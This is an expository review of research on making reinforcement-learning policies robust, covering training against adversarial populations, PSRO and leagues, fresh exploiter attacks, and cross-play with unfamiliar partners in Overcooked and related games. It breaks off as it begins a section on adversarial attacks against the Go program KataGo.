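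Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, use an example to explain why training against a single opponent may not be enough. A robot is learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to push north at every step and may fall over when the wind stops. If the adversary picks a new random gust at every step, the robot learns that gusts cancel out. Neither adversary prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side. With several adversaries, one of which acts in each episode, the robot can face a steady north wind in one episode and a steady south wind in the next.

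The protagonist still maximises its average performance across opponents, while exploitability depends on the worst case. A policy can lose badly to one opponent in ten and keep a high average by doing well against the other nine.

### Eighty opponents in Laser Tag

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by tagging each other with a beam of light. Czempin and Gleave trained victims for 25 million steps, either by self-play or against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. They trained five victims of each kind and made three fresh attacks on each, lasting up to 50 million steps.

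The adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of self-play victims, and almost twice as many to get ahead of victims trained with 80 opponents. Victims trained with larger populations of opponents generally took longer to overtake, but the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew.

This defence used about 2 billion training steps across 81 policies, compared with 25 million for self-play, because every opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist. It added less than 15 million steps to the attacker's training. Czempin and Gleave argue that the defence can still be worthwhile if the defender limits how often outsiders can query the policy. They also point out that more self-play is usually no use once a policy has converged, whereas a defender with spare computation can use it to train a population.

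Adversaries that kept training beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average return fell after about 20 million steps, so by 50 million steps self-play looked like the better defence. Czempin and Gleave suspect the attacks on self-play were unstable. A real attacker could keep the best adversary from earlier in training, so this late decline offers little protection.

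Some of the self-play victims resisted attack, while others failed quickly. Attacks on population-trained victims gave more consistent results. An engineer who can deploy only one policy may value that consistency even if the average gain in robustness is small.

### Two opponents and a useless message channel

Czempin and Gleave's other game, Simple Push, has an aggressor, a defender and two landmarks. One landmark is the real target, and only the defender knows which. The aggressor does better the closer it is to the target and the further away the defender is. It has to infer the target from the defender's movements, so the defender may be able to mislead it.

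Attacks on self-play policies failed in the original version of this game. Czempin and Gleave then added a message channel in which each player sends the other a token from a fixed set at every step. The tokens don't affect movement or reward, so an optimal player ignores them, just as an optimal robot in the box task ignores the person. In a small test with sets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens, attacks succeeded with 50 or more and failed with fewer than 25.

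Only the number of irrelevant inputs differed between versions of the task. A self-play partner may settle on a few tokens and give the victim little practice at ignoring the rest. But training became less stable as the channel grew, so the victims with more tokens may have been worse players to begin with.

With 50 tokens, an adversary playing the defender earned almost twice the return of an ordinary defender. Czempin and Gleave therefore trained new aggressors against 2, 4, 8 or 16 defenders. After adversaries had trained against them for 25 million steps, these aggressors still did about as well as a self-play aggressor does against its usual partner. The adversaries gained an advantage only with further training, and it was still small after 50 million steps.

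In Simple Push, two opponents worked as well as sixteen. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game allows only a handful of broad strategies, far fewer than Laser Tag. They also suggest that a little variety may be enough to remove a weakness that comes from the message channel. They expect the number of opponents a policy needs to depend more on the number of distinct strategies than on the number of states. That would make population training practical in some large environments, but two games are too few to test the idea.

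### Swapping adversaries between robots

Vinitsky and colleagues tried smaller populations on simulated robots that have to keep moving while an adversary adds its own commands to their motor commands. The adversary's commands can be up to a quarter of the robot's maximum.

Vinitsky and colleagues first trained robots against one adversary each, then tested them against the adversaries from other training runs. The robots did well against their own adversaries but very badly against the others. When the researchers repeated the test with robots trained against three adversaries each, the robots generally did well against the adversaries from all the runs.

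The swaps prove that the single-adversary robots had serious weaknesses, because the swapped adversaries found them. The swaps are much weaker evidence that the other robots were safe, because each was a transferred attack in which the adversary had no chance to adapt to its new target.

The two halves of the test also used different adversaries. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a group of three got about a third as much as a lone one. Vinitsky and colleagues reported the average result against each group of three, which could hide one damaging adversary. They acknowledge that these adversaries may have been weaker. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of robot against the same adversaries, and a stronger test would train new adversaries against each kind.

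### Adversaries or randomised dynamics?

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots on combinations of high and low friction in different body parts, which the motor adversaries could not fully imitate. They trained some robots without an adversary, varying friction and torso mass at random. The table gives the mean return over ten training runs for a hopping robot, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant".

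| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the hopper's return by 75%, but the half-cheetah's by only 7% and the ant's by 2%. In another set of tests, which varied the friction of the whole robot and the mass of its torso, the hopper did slightly worse after training against one adversary than after training against none.

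Random physics gave the best results for the hopper and the ant and by far the worst for the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah had trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value, and it learned to run well at the low end but did poorly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, random physics became the most robust method in their tests. Wide variation can therefore backfire when a policy maximises its average return, because the policy may specialise in part of the range. Adversaries avoid this to some extent because they gain by finding conditions where the policy is weak.

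More adversaries didn't always help. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the hopper against up to eleven, and its test return was highest with three. They suspect that in larger groups each adversary got too little practice. Czempin and Gleave avoided this problem by giving every opponent a full training run, so their method takes n + 1 times as much training as self-play.

### Adding best responses to a growing pool

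In population training, the number of opponents is fixed and all of them keep adapting to the same protagonist. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead build up a pool of frozen policies for each side:

1. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks one policy from its pool, and find the equilibrium. This is a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain by changing its odds.
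3. For each side, train a best response to the other side's mixture and add it to the pool.
4. Repeat.

The final product is a mixture of policies. The player picks one at random at the start of each game and uses it until the end.

Step 3 amounts to a new attack on the current mixture. If neither side can gain by switching to an exact best response, the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game and nobody can exploit it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that PSRO reaches this point in finite games. In practice, step 3 uses reinforcement learning, which may miss a winning response, so the process can stall while the mixture is still exploitable.

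Fictitious play is an older, simpler related method. It trains each new policy as a best response to an equal mixture of all earlier opponents, so there is no table to solve. Both methods keep old opponents because a policy that trains only against the latest one can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A league adds specialist agents, as in the version Ding describes for AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019. The league's main agents train against themselves and earlier versions of every agent. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses shared across the league.

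### A fresh exploiter in Street Fighter

Ding's 2026 thesis includes an earlier comparison of these methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Each method started from a policy trained against the game's built-in opponent. In independent PPO, which uses no pool, the two players learn against each other's current policy. For each method, Ding froze the highest-rated policy and trained a new PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

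The table gives Elo ratings, as used in chess. Paired figures are for policies playing on the left and right of the screen, and training steps are for the left side.

| Training | Steps | Best rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 million | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
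| PSRO | 176 million | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 million | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training used 14 times as many steps as independent PPO and produced much stronger players. On the left side, its 600-point rating lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games. But the fresh exploiters beat the league's policies about as often as they beat those from independent PPO. Human players could also defeat the trained policies fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and timing low kicks.

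Ding concludes that training against other learners helps, because nearly all the win rates against the resulting policies are below the 99% recorded against policies trained only with the built-in opponent. The improvement is small, and independent PPO achieves it without a pool of opponents.

However, the test may be unfair to PSRO and fictitious self-play. Their guarantees apply to the whole mixture, but Ding attacked a single policy from each pool. An exploiter can learn to beat one known policy more easily than a player that might be using any of several. The table also doesn't show how long the exploiters had to train. A league policy could have taken much more training to beat, as the population-trained victims did in Laser Tag, and still have lost 94% of its games.

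### Well-tuned self-play

Some games are small enough for a computer to find the true best response to a policy, so the policy can't appear hard to exploit just because the attacker was weak. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed true best responses in a version of liar's dice and four board games in which the players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act.

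One study compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. It tested 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, then retrained the best five with new random seeds. PPO and two similar methods, all using self-play, had the lowest exploitability overall. PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In one version of the board game Hex, it found an exact equilibrium, but only with some seeds. A method based on fictitious play occasionally matched PPO but usually did worse.

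Rudolph and colleagues think earlier studies may have underrated PPO because they tuned it badly, possibly by making the policy-entropy bonus too small. Rudolph and colleagues therefore used a larger bonus than is usual in single-agent tasks. In self-play, both players earn this bonus, so it also makes the opponent's behaviour more varied. Well-tuned self-play may therefore already include some of the variety that a population of opponents is supposed to add.

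They stress that the comparison has limits. It covers five games, four of which are similar, and only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. PSRO also has to divide its 10 million steps among many best responses, and early tests suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving with more training.

Changes to the learning algorithm can reduce exploitability further. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, a method whose policies were more than 15% less exploitable than those of PPO and similar methods in games where exploitability can be measured exactly. VRPO needed only about 5% more computation, whereas adding even two opponents triples the computation required by Czempin and Gleave's method.

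### Can one policy hold several strategies?

Training against varied opponents is of limited use if the policy can't represent the responses they call for. On a race track, for example, the best way past a slower car might be on the left or on the right, but not through the middle. Policies for continuous controls, such as steering, often sample from a bell-shaped distribution centred on one action. Such a policy has to either favour one side, which makes it predictable, or spread its choices across both sides and the middle.

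*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) combines fictitious play with a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action in steps. This kind of policy can give high probability to both left and right and almost none to the middle.

Karthikeyan and Pant compared DiffFP in a racing simulator with another method that can represent several kinds of action. Starting behind the leader, DiffFP's car closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 races, compared with 3 for the other method. In traffic with unfamiliar cars, DiffFP's car crashed in 4 of 20 races and the other method's car crashed in 11. They report in the abstract that DiffFP's success rates were 30 times higher than the alternatives, but the paper's head-to-head tables show no gap that large.

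These unfamiliar opponents had not trained against DiffFP, so the tests are closer to Vinitsky and colleagues' swaps than to fresh attacks. Karthikeyan and Pant also estimated exploitability by training best responses, and DiffFP had the lowest estimate. But two standard methods also appeared to have low exploitability in the racing game, even though one often drove in loops and the other often left the track. The learned best responses were probably too weak to exploit such obvious failures.

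In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues asked whether populations would still help if a single adversary could mix several strategies. Karthikeyan and Pant's results with DiffFP give a hint. They tested it in a game where a team tries to mislead an adversary about its goal, and compared it with a standard method trained with two extra adversaries, following Czempin and Gleave. The extra training made the standard method's adversary much more effective, but DiffFP performed comparably without a population. It is unknown whether DiffFP would do as well under a fresh attack by a strong learner.

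### Which kind of diversity lowers exploitability?

Different random seeds don't guarantee that opponents will behave differently. Vinitsky and colleagues expect all the adversaries to end up alike if the robot has only one weakness to exploit. Several versions of PSRO therefore reward each new policy for being different from those already in the pool.

The usual way to measure diversity is to compare policies by their results against the current opponents. Suppose a pool has two policies and faces two opponents. Policy X beats the first and loses to the second, for payoffs of (1, −1), while policy Y has payoffs of (−1, 1). A player can get any payoffs on the line between these two points by mixing X and Y. Researchers call this set of achievable payoffs the gamescape, and many diversity measures give higher scores to policies that enlarge it.

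Yao and colleagues show that enlarging a pool's gamescape, the set of payoffs that mixtures of its policies can get against the pool, need not make the pool harder to exploit. Suppose the pool has two policies. A policy that resigns every game has payoffs of (−1, −1) against them. These payoffs lie outside the gamescape, so the policy counts as diverse, although no sensible player would use it. Another new policy might have the same payoffs as one already in the pool but beat a third opponent that the existing policy loses to. If that opponent isn't in the pool yet, adding the new policy doesn't enlarge the gamescape. In Yao and colleagues' own counterexample, based on rock-paper-scissors, adding a policy that enlarges the gamescape leaves the pool's guaranteed payoff at 0.2, while adding one that doesn't enlarge it raises the guaranteed payoff to 0.33.

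They propose comparing what policies do instead of how they score. The policy hull is the set of all mixtures of policies in the pool, and population exploitability is the exploitability of the best mixture in it. If one pool's hull contains another's, its population exploitability can't be higher, because it offers every mixture that the smaller one does. Yao and colleagues therefore train each new policy π to maximise

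payoff against the opponent's mixture + λ · min_μ D(π, μ)

where μ ranges over the hull and λ sets how much diversity is worth. D is the average, over the states that come up in play, of

Σ_a π(a | s) · ln[π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

If π always picks an action that μ picks a tenth of the time, the sum for that state is ln 10, about 2.3. If both pick actions with the same probabilities, it is 0. Because the measure takes the minimum over μ, π scores above 0 only if no mixture of existing policies already behaves the same way.

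This measure doesn't depend on current payoffs, but a policy far from the hull isn't necessarily useful. The policy that always resigns may also be far from the hull, and adding it leaves population exploitability unchanged. The payoff term has to keep such policies out, so the result depends on λ. Yao and colleagues found that the best value was usually above zero but varied between games, and they give no rule for choosing it.

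In experiments, the method produced less exploitable policies than other versions of PSRO in a small poker game and in a game built from the results of 888 StarCraft II policies. In Goofspiel, a card game, it won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO. All three games are much simpler than the full game of StarCraft II.

### Opponents that make sense

Resigning is a problem in cooperative games as well, which is why Lauffer and colleagues required their Overcooked adversary to be rational. In their example, the victim chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. The players do well with A and C or with B and D. E is bad for both players whatever the victim does, so an ordinary adversary always chooses E and the victim learns nothing.

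Rational Policy Gradient (2025) rules out E because E isn't a best response to any partner. If the victim always plays A, the adversary plays D, and the victim can improve by playing B more often. The only stable outcome is for the victim to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it half the full reward with any rational partner.

Lauffer and colleagues keep an adversary rational by giving it a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to do well with the manipulator, which learns to steer the adversary towards behaviour that fails with the victim. In zero-sum games the rationality constraint makes no difference, because an adversary that hurts the victim as much as possible is already playing a best response.

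Lauffer and colleagues tested victim policies in a game where two players earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour, but neither can observe the other's position. They kept each victim fixed and trained rational adversaries against it. In the most revealing attack, they searched for adversary behaviour that the victim handled badly but another policy could handle well.

| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Reward under this attack |
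|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| In a pair rewarded for being different | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary using this kind of attack | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The victim from the diverse pair was almost as easy to exploit as the self-play victim. The victims that had trained against adversaries looking for their mistakes were much harder to exploit, although one of them had faced the same kind of attack in training.

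The choice of attack also changed the ranking. When Lauffer and colleagues used rational adversaries that simply minimised the victim's reward, the self-play victim and the victim from the diverse pair both scored 0.96, higher than the other two. Testing with that attack alone would have made the two weakest policies look the most robust.

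## Does wider coverage help with unfamiliar partners?

In a fully cooperative game, the players share one reward, so a partner has no reason to attack. A policy can still do badly with a partner it did not train with. These failures show the effects of narrow training without an adversary searching for the worst state. In the cooking game Overcooked, training on more states prevents many of these failures. Wider coverage helps much less when separately trained players have learned different conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work only if both players share them.

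To measure the problem, researchers train several teams separately and then swap their members. If team A consists of policies A₁ and A₂, and team B of B₁ and B₂, then

self-play score of A = J(A₁, A₂)

cross-play score of A and B = ½ · [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

A large gap between average self-play and cross-play scores means that the policies depend on the partners they trained with. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) distinguish three causes in *OvercookedV2*. Some training runs may have produced poor policies, and some teams may have incompatible conventions. Some policies may also fail in states that their own partners never led them into, which is the only one of the three causes that is purely a matter of coverage.

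### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues first built a small game in which only coverage can go wrong. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob sees which of 2N light bulbs comes on and guesses the animal. Pressing button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so an even-numbered bulb always means a cat. Both players gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

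Agents from ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners but failed with partners from other pairs. Suppose one Alice always presses button 3. Her Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7, so he learns nothing about the others. If he plays with an Alice who prefers button 5, he sees bulb 10 or 11 and doesn't know what it means.

The researchers trained a second Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons uniformly at random, and he scored perfectly with every partner. Switching to an Alice who always presses button 5 gives an infinite density ratio for the first Bob, because he never saw her bulbs in training, but a ratio of only N for the second.

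Unlike in the box task, random behaviour gives good coverage here, because Alice can reach any button in a single step.

### Starting in states that strangers produce

In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Gessler and colleagues played with some published agents, which often got stuck if a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

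To find out how much of the self-play/cross-play gap comes from unfamiliar states, they trained ten policies by ordinary self-play and ten with a method called state augmentation:

1. Pair the ten policies in every combination, record their games and store every tenth state.
2. Train each policy in self-play, starting each episode from a randomly chosen stored state.
3. Empty the store and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

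Both groups trained for the same number of steps. Under state augmentation, a policy may start in a situation that an unfamiliar partner helped create, but it always continues with a copy of itself. Two different policies never learn together, which is meant to keep them from developing a shared convention.

The table gives average scores in the five standard kitchens, with self-play first and cross-play second.

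| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | State augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |

In Counter Circuit, state augmentation raised the number of soups that unfamiliar partners delivered per game from about three to seven. It closed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. The Coordination Ring figure understates the improvement, because some of the augmented policies also found a faster way to work with their own partners. The augmented policies' cross-play score there was 198, close to the 214 that ordinary policies scored in self-play.

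Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from poor coverage of states. But the remaining gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit are large, possibly because the policies practised starting from situations that arise with unfamiliar partners, but never with a partner who kept behaving like an unfamiliar one.

The test also favoured state augmentation, because the stored states came from games among the same ten policies that later met in cross-play. Each policy had therefore practised in states that its test partners helped to produce. An engineer preparing a robot for unfamiliar partners usually can't collect such states in advance. Pairing the policies with a second, separately trained group of ten would show how much of the benefit carries over to new partners.

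In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) started training episodes from states that came up in games between two people. They then tested the policies in situations with an obvious right answer, such as picking up a finished soup from a counter or taking over from a partner who has stopped moving. The varied starts generally raised scores on these tests. But the average reward with 20 simulated human partners stayed the same or fell, depending on which kind of partner the policy had trained with. Wider coverage may therefore improve a policy in rare situations without raising its average reward, and a test that measures only the average would miss that benefit.

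No trained policy passed more than 65% of Knott and colleagues' tests. A hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests with unusual states and, among tests that didn't require memory, 95% of those with unusual partners, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

### When the recipe is hidden

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see everything, so they never need to tell each other anything. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to change this. Each cook sees only two cells in every direction. In the new kitchens, only one cook can see which of two recipes is wanted, and a wrong delivery loses 20 points.

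The six kitchens come in three types. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, a cook can press a button that displays the recipe, which incurs a small penalty. The Test-Time kitchens have no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. The Demo Cook kitchens have neither, so the second cook has to work out the recipe from what the first one puts in the pot.

The table compares four training methods, again with self-play first and cross-play second. Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play are existing methods for working with strangers.

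| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
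| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

State augmentation left a gap of about 180 points in the Grounded ring kitchen. Its cross-play score there was −16, below the 0 that a team would score by doing nothing.

Recordings of the games show why. Self-play teams had learned to signal the recipe with arbitrary codes, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. When an unfamiliar partner used a different code, some agents stopped working and others kept delivering the wrong soup.

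A small change to the Button Game shows why more coverage doesn't solve this. Suppose there are two buttons, and each lights its own bulb whichever animal Alice saw. One team may learn that the left bulb means a cat, and another that it means a dog. Both Bobs have seen both bulbs thousands of times, yet each is wrong every time when paired with the other's Alice. Training with an Alice who presses at random no longer helps, because the bulb then carries no information about the animal.

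State augmentation helped most in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. This fits the same explanation, because an onion in the pot is direct evidence that the recipe contains onions, much as an even-numbered bulb always means a cat in the original Button Game. But the gain in the wide Demo Cook kitchen was only 20 points, so the explanation may be incomplete.

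Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020 to prevent arbitrary codes. It uses symmetries, which are changes of label that leave the game the same. Here the two ingredients are interchangeable, so the method randomly swaps their labels for each cook in each episode. A cook then can't rely on a rule such as "stand on the left for onions", because the partner may see the onions as broccoli.

Other-Play raised cross-play scores in most of the kitchens, but they stayed close to zero in the Grounded and Test-Time ones. One reason may be that some codes still work when the labels are swapped. For example, one team could learn "I put down the ingredient we need" and another "I put down the ingredient we don't need", and the two teams would misunderstand each other. The method also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance.

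Fictitious Co-Play applies population training to cooperation. Gessler and colleagues trained eight self-play policies, saved three versions of each from different stages of training, and then trained a new policy to work with all 24. The earlier versions prepare the new policy for less skilled partners. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in all four Grounded and Test-Time kitchens, but the worst in the two Demo Cook kitchens.

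Its gaps are small partly because its self-play scores are low. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen the gap is only about 21 points, but the team delivers almost nothing with any partner. Gessler and colleagues note that their population was small and that even self-play was unfamiliar to these policies, because each had trained only with the 24 others and never with a copy of itself.

### Programs written for strangers

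Coding agents have since closed most of these gaps. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, 2026) gave language models the rules of OvercookedV2 and told them to write a program that would work well with independently written partners. The models could run and revise their programs, but only in games with their own policies.

In five of the six kitchens, programs by GPT-6 Astra scored at most 7 points less with strangers than in self-play. In the Grounded ring kitchen, for example, the two scores were 152 and 150. The gap was largest in the sixth, the wide Test-Time kitchen, at 37 points. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 did better there, scoring 231 and 218.

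These programs had not practised with a wider range of partners. Some adapt during the game by forming a convention with their partner. In a Test-Time kitchen with two recipes, for example, the cook can learn from a single wrong delivery that a signal means the opposite of what it assumed.

Programs written by the same model might also be compatible because the model tends to use the same conventions. Chirra and colleagues found that programs by models from different families were compatible too, and that the approach worked in newly designed kitchens. The models may still have learned similar conventions from similar text, but this helps with human partners if people share those conventions.

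### Covering responses instead of states

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, propose covering the best responses to different partners. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response.

This set can be much smaller than the set of states. In the original Button Game, no matter how many bulbs there are, Bob needs only one policy, which is to check whether the bulb's number is even. In the version with two ambiguous bulbs, he needs two policies, one for each code. Czempin and Gleave reason similarly when they guess that the number of opponents needed in training depends more on strategies than on states.

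Rahman and colleagues' method, L-BRDiv, trains K policies π₁, ..., π_K together with K partners σ₁, ..., σ_K. It maximises the total return of the matching pairs, subject to two conditions for every i ≠ j:

J(π_i, σ_i) ≥ J(π_j, σ_i) + τ

J(π_i, σ_i) ≥ J(π_i, σ_j) + τ

The small margin τ stops the method from finding the same pair twice. A final policy then trains with all K partners and has to learn which response each one needs.

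Earlier methods rewarded teams for doing badly with each other's members, which can exclude useful partners. In one of Rahman and colleagues' games, two players walk to corners of a grid. They earn 10 points if both go to A or both go to B, and 8 if both go to C or both go to D. They earn nothing if one goes to A and the other to B, or one to C and the other to D, and 6 if they choose any other two different corners. A player who goes to C does best with a partner who also goes to C, but still earns 6 with one who goes to A. The earlier methods penalised those 6 points and missed some of the corners. L-BRDiv requires only that the 8 points for matching exceed the 6 for not matching, and it found all four corners.

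The final policies trained with L-BRDiv's partners did significantly better with unfamiliar hand-written partners in three of four small games. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting objects, L-BRDiv found five of the six best responses in three of four runs, and four in the other run. Finding every best response could be much harder in a game with more strategies.

Learning every best response is also not enough if the policy can't tell which one to use. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-step game in which two players each pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. One partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second. No policy can play the best response to both, because it has to choose before seeing what its partner does.

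### Partners that expose a weakness

ROTATE keeps generating new partners that the current policy handles badly. It measures this by regret, the difference between what the best possible policy would earn with partner σ and what π earns:

regret(π, σ) = max_π′ J(π′, σ) − J(π, σ)

A partner that fails with everyone causes no regret, since no teammate could do better. But a partner can raise regret by cooperating with its chosen teammate and sabotaging everyone else. ROTATE discourages this by also rewarding the partner for being able to work well with some teammate when they start from the states it reaches with π.

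Wang and colleagues checked this in a small game with an action that ends the game at a loss. Partners trained on ordinary regret chose this action almost every time in more than a third of the game's 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never did. They also tested the policies with 9 to 13 unseen partners in each of six larger tasks, including the five standard kitchens. ROTATE had the highest average score in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone.

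The most helpful partners were not always the best to train with. In Counter Circuit, policies did best with unfamiliar partners when ROTATE gave moderate weight to the training partners' competence. A partner that can work with almost any policy exposes few weaknesses in the policy being trained.

More variety among partners can also make learning too hard. Knott and colleagues found that policies trained with a group of models imitating human players had better test scores and average reward than those trained with a single model. Groups of more varied, hand-designed partners mostly had no effect or made the policies worse. The researchers suspect that these groups were too difficult to learn from, and that a larger network or longer training might help.

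### Are other training runs a fair sample of strangers?

Cross-play normally pairs policies trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds. If they all learn the same convention, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores is small, even though the policies could fail with a different kind of partner.

Cramped Room seems to be an example of this. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap there, but Lauffer and colleagues made a self-play policy fail in the same kitchen by pairing it with a counterclockwise partner. Lauffer and colleagues also trained two groups of self-play policies in Forced Coordination with different entropy bonuses. The policies often worked well with others from their own group but were completely incompatible with those from the other group.

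The gap also depends on the training setup. For ordinary self-play in Cramped Room, *OvercookedV2* reports a gap of 2 points, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a gap of 66 points.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether implementation details matter for Other-Play. They wrote 22 versions for Yokai, a cooperative card game, varying things such as the type of memory network and the learning-rate schedule, and discarded the 11 with poor self-play scores. Policies from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, which is not a meaningful difference.

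This supports using random seeds as a stand-in for separate programmers who follow the same method. It provides little evidence about strangers who use another method, or about people. Wolski and colleagues also tested only one game, and Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary choices that might differ between versions.

### Many kitchens and human partners

Another way to widen coverage is to keep the same partner and vary the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained policies by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible ones. A policy trained in a single kitchen can memorise a sequence such as walking to the third cell and picking something up, but one that gets a new kitchen every time has to respond to where the objects and its partner are.

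They excluded the five standard kitchens from training and used them for testing. On average, the policies still had higher cross-play scores there than policies trained in those kitchens with Fictitious Co-Play or with E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner's actions partly random. All the methods trained for 3 billion steps. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored 0 in 100 new kitchens, but this mainly shows that training in one kitchen doesn't prepare a policy for another.

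Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the policies, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. With people, the policies trained in many kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had the advantage of training in the test kitchens. People still rated the policies trained in many kitchens as better to work with, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these policies adapted more to their human partners, which can lower the score if the person is following a poor plan.

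The choice of training kitchens can also matter. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) selected them from a set of 6,000 and tested the policies with a model tuned to behave like a person. Selecting kitchens by the policy's return worked better than selecting them by regret.

A policy can also learn to adapt to a new partner from their recent games together. *CooT* (2025) tested this in Coordination Ring with 36 people, who each played 32 rounds with four kinds of agent. Half of them preferred the adaptive agent, compared with a quarter if all four were equally popular. Many said it coordinated better as they kept playing.

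Rare failures are hard to find in studies with people. Knott and colleagues tried human trials first, but people's play varied so much that comparing the policies' robustness would have required a huge number of participants. Simulated people are easier to test with in large numbers. For the card game Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used bots that other researchers had trained on more than 147,000 human games. They gave a coding agent a written description of conventions that human players use, then trained a policy by self-play while keeping it close to the program the agent wrote. This policy scored higher with the bots than any other method they tested.

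## Do broadly trained systems withstand a newly trained attacker?

Unlike an unfamiliar partner, which exposes a policy's weaknesses by accident, an attacker searches for them and can search again after engineers fix the first one. Researchers have tested defences against such attackers most thoroughly in Go. Their attacks beat a program far stronger than any human player, and after they tried three defences, new attacks beat the defended programs too. The defences did almost stop the original attack from working, and some of the new attacks failed when the program searched further ahead.

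### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches by trying out sequences of moves and applying the network to the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is superhuman with 128 or more visits per move.

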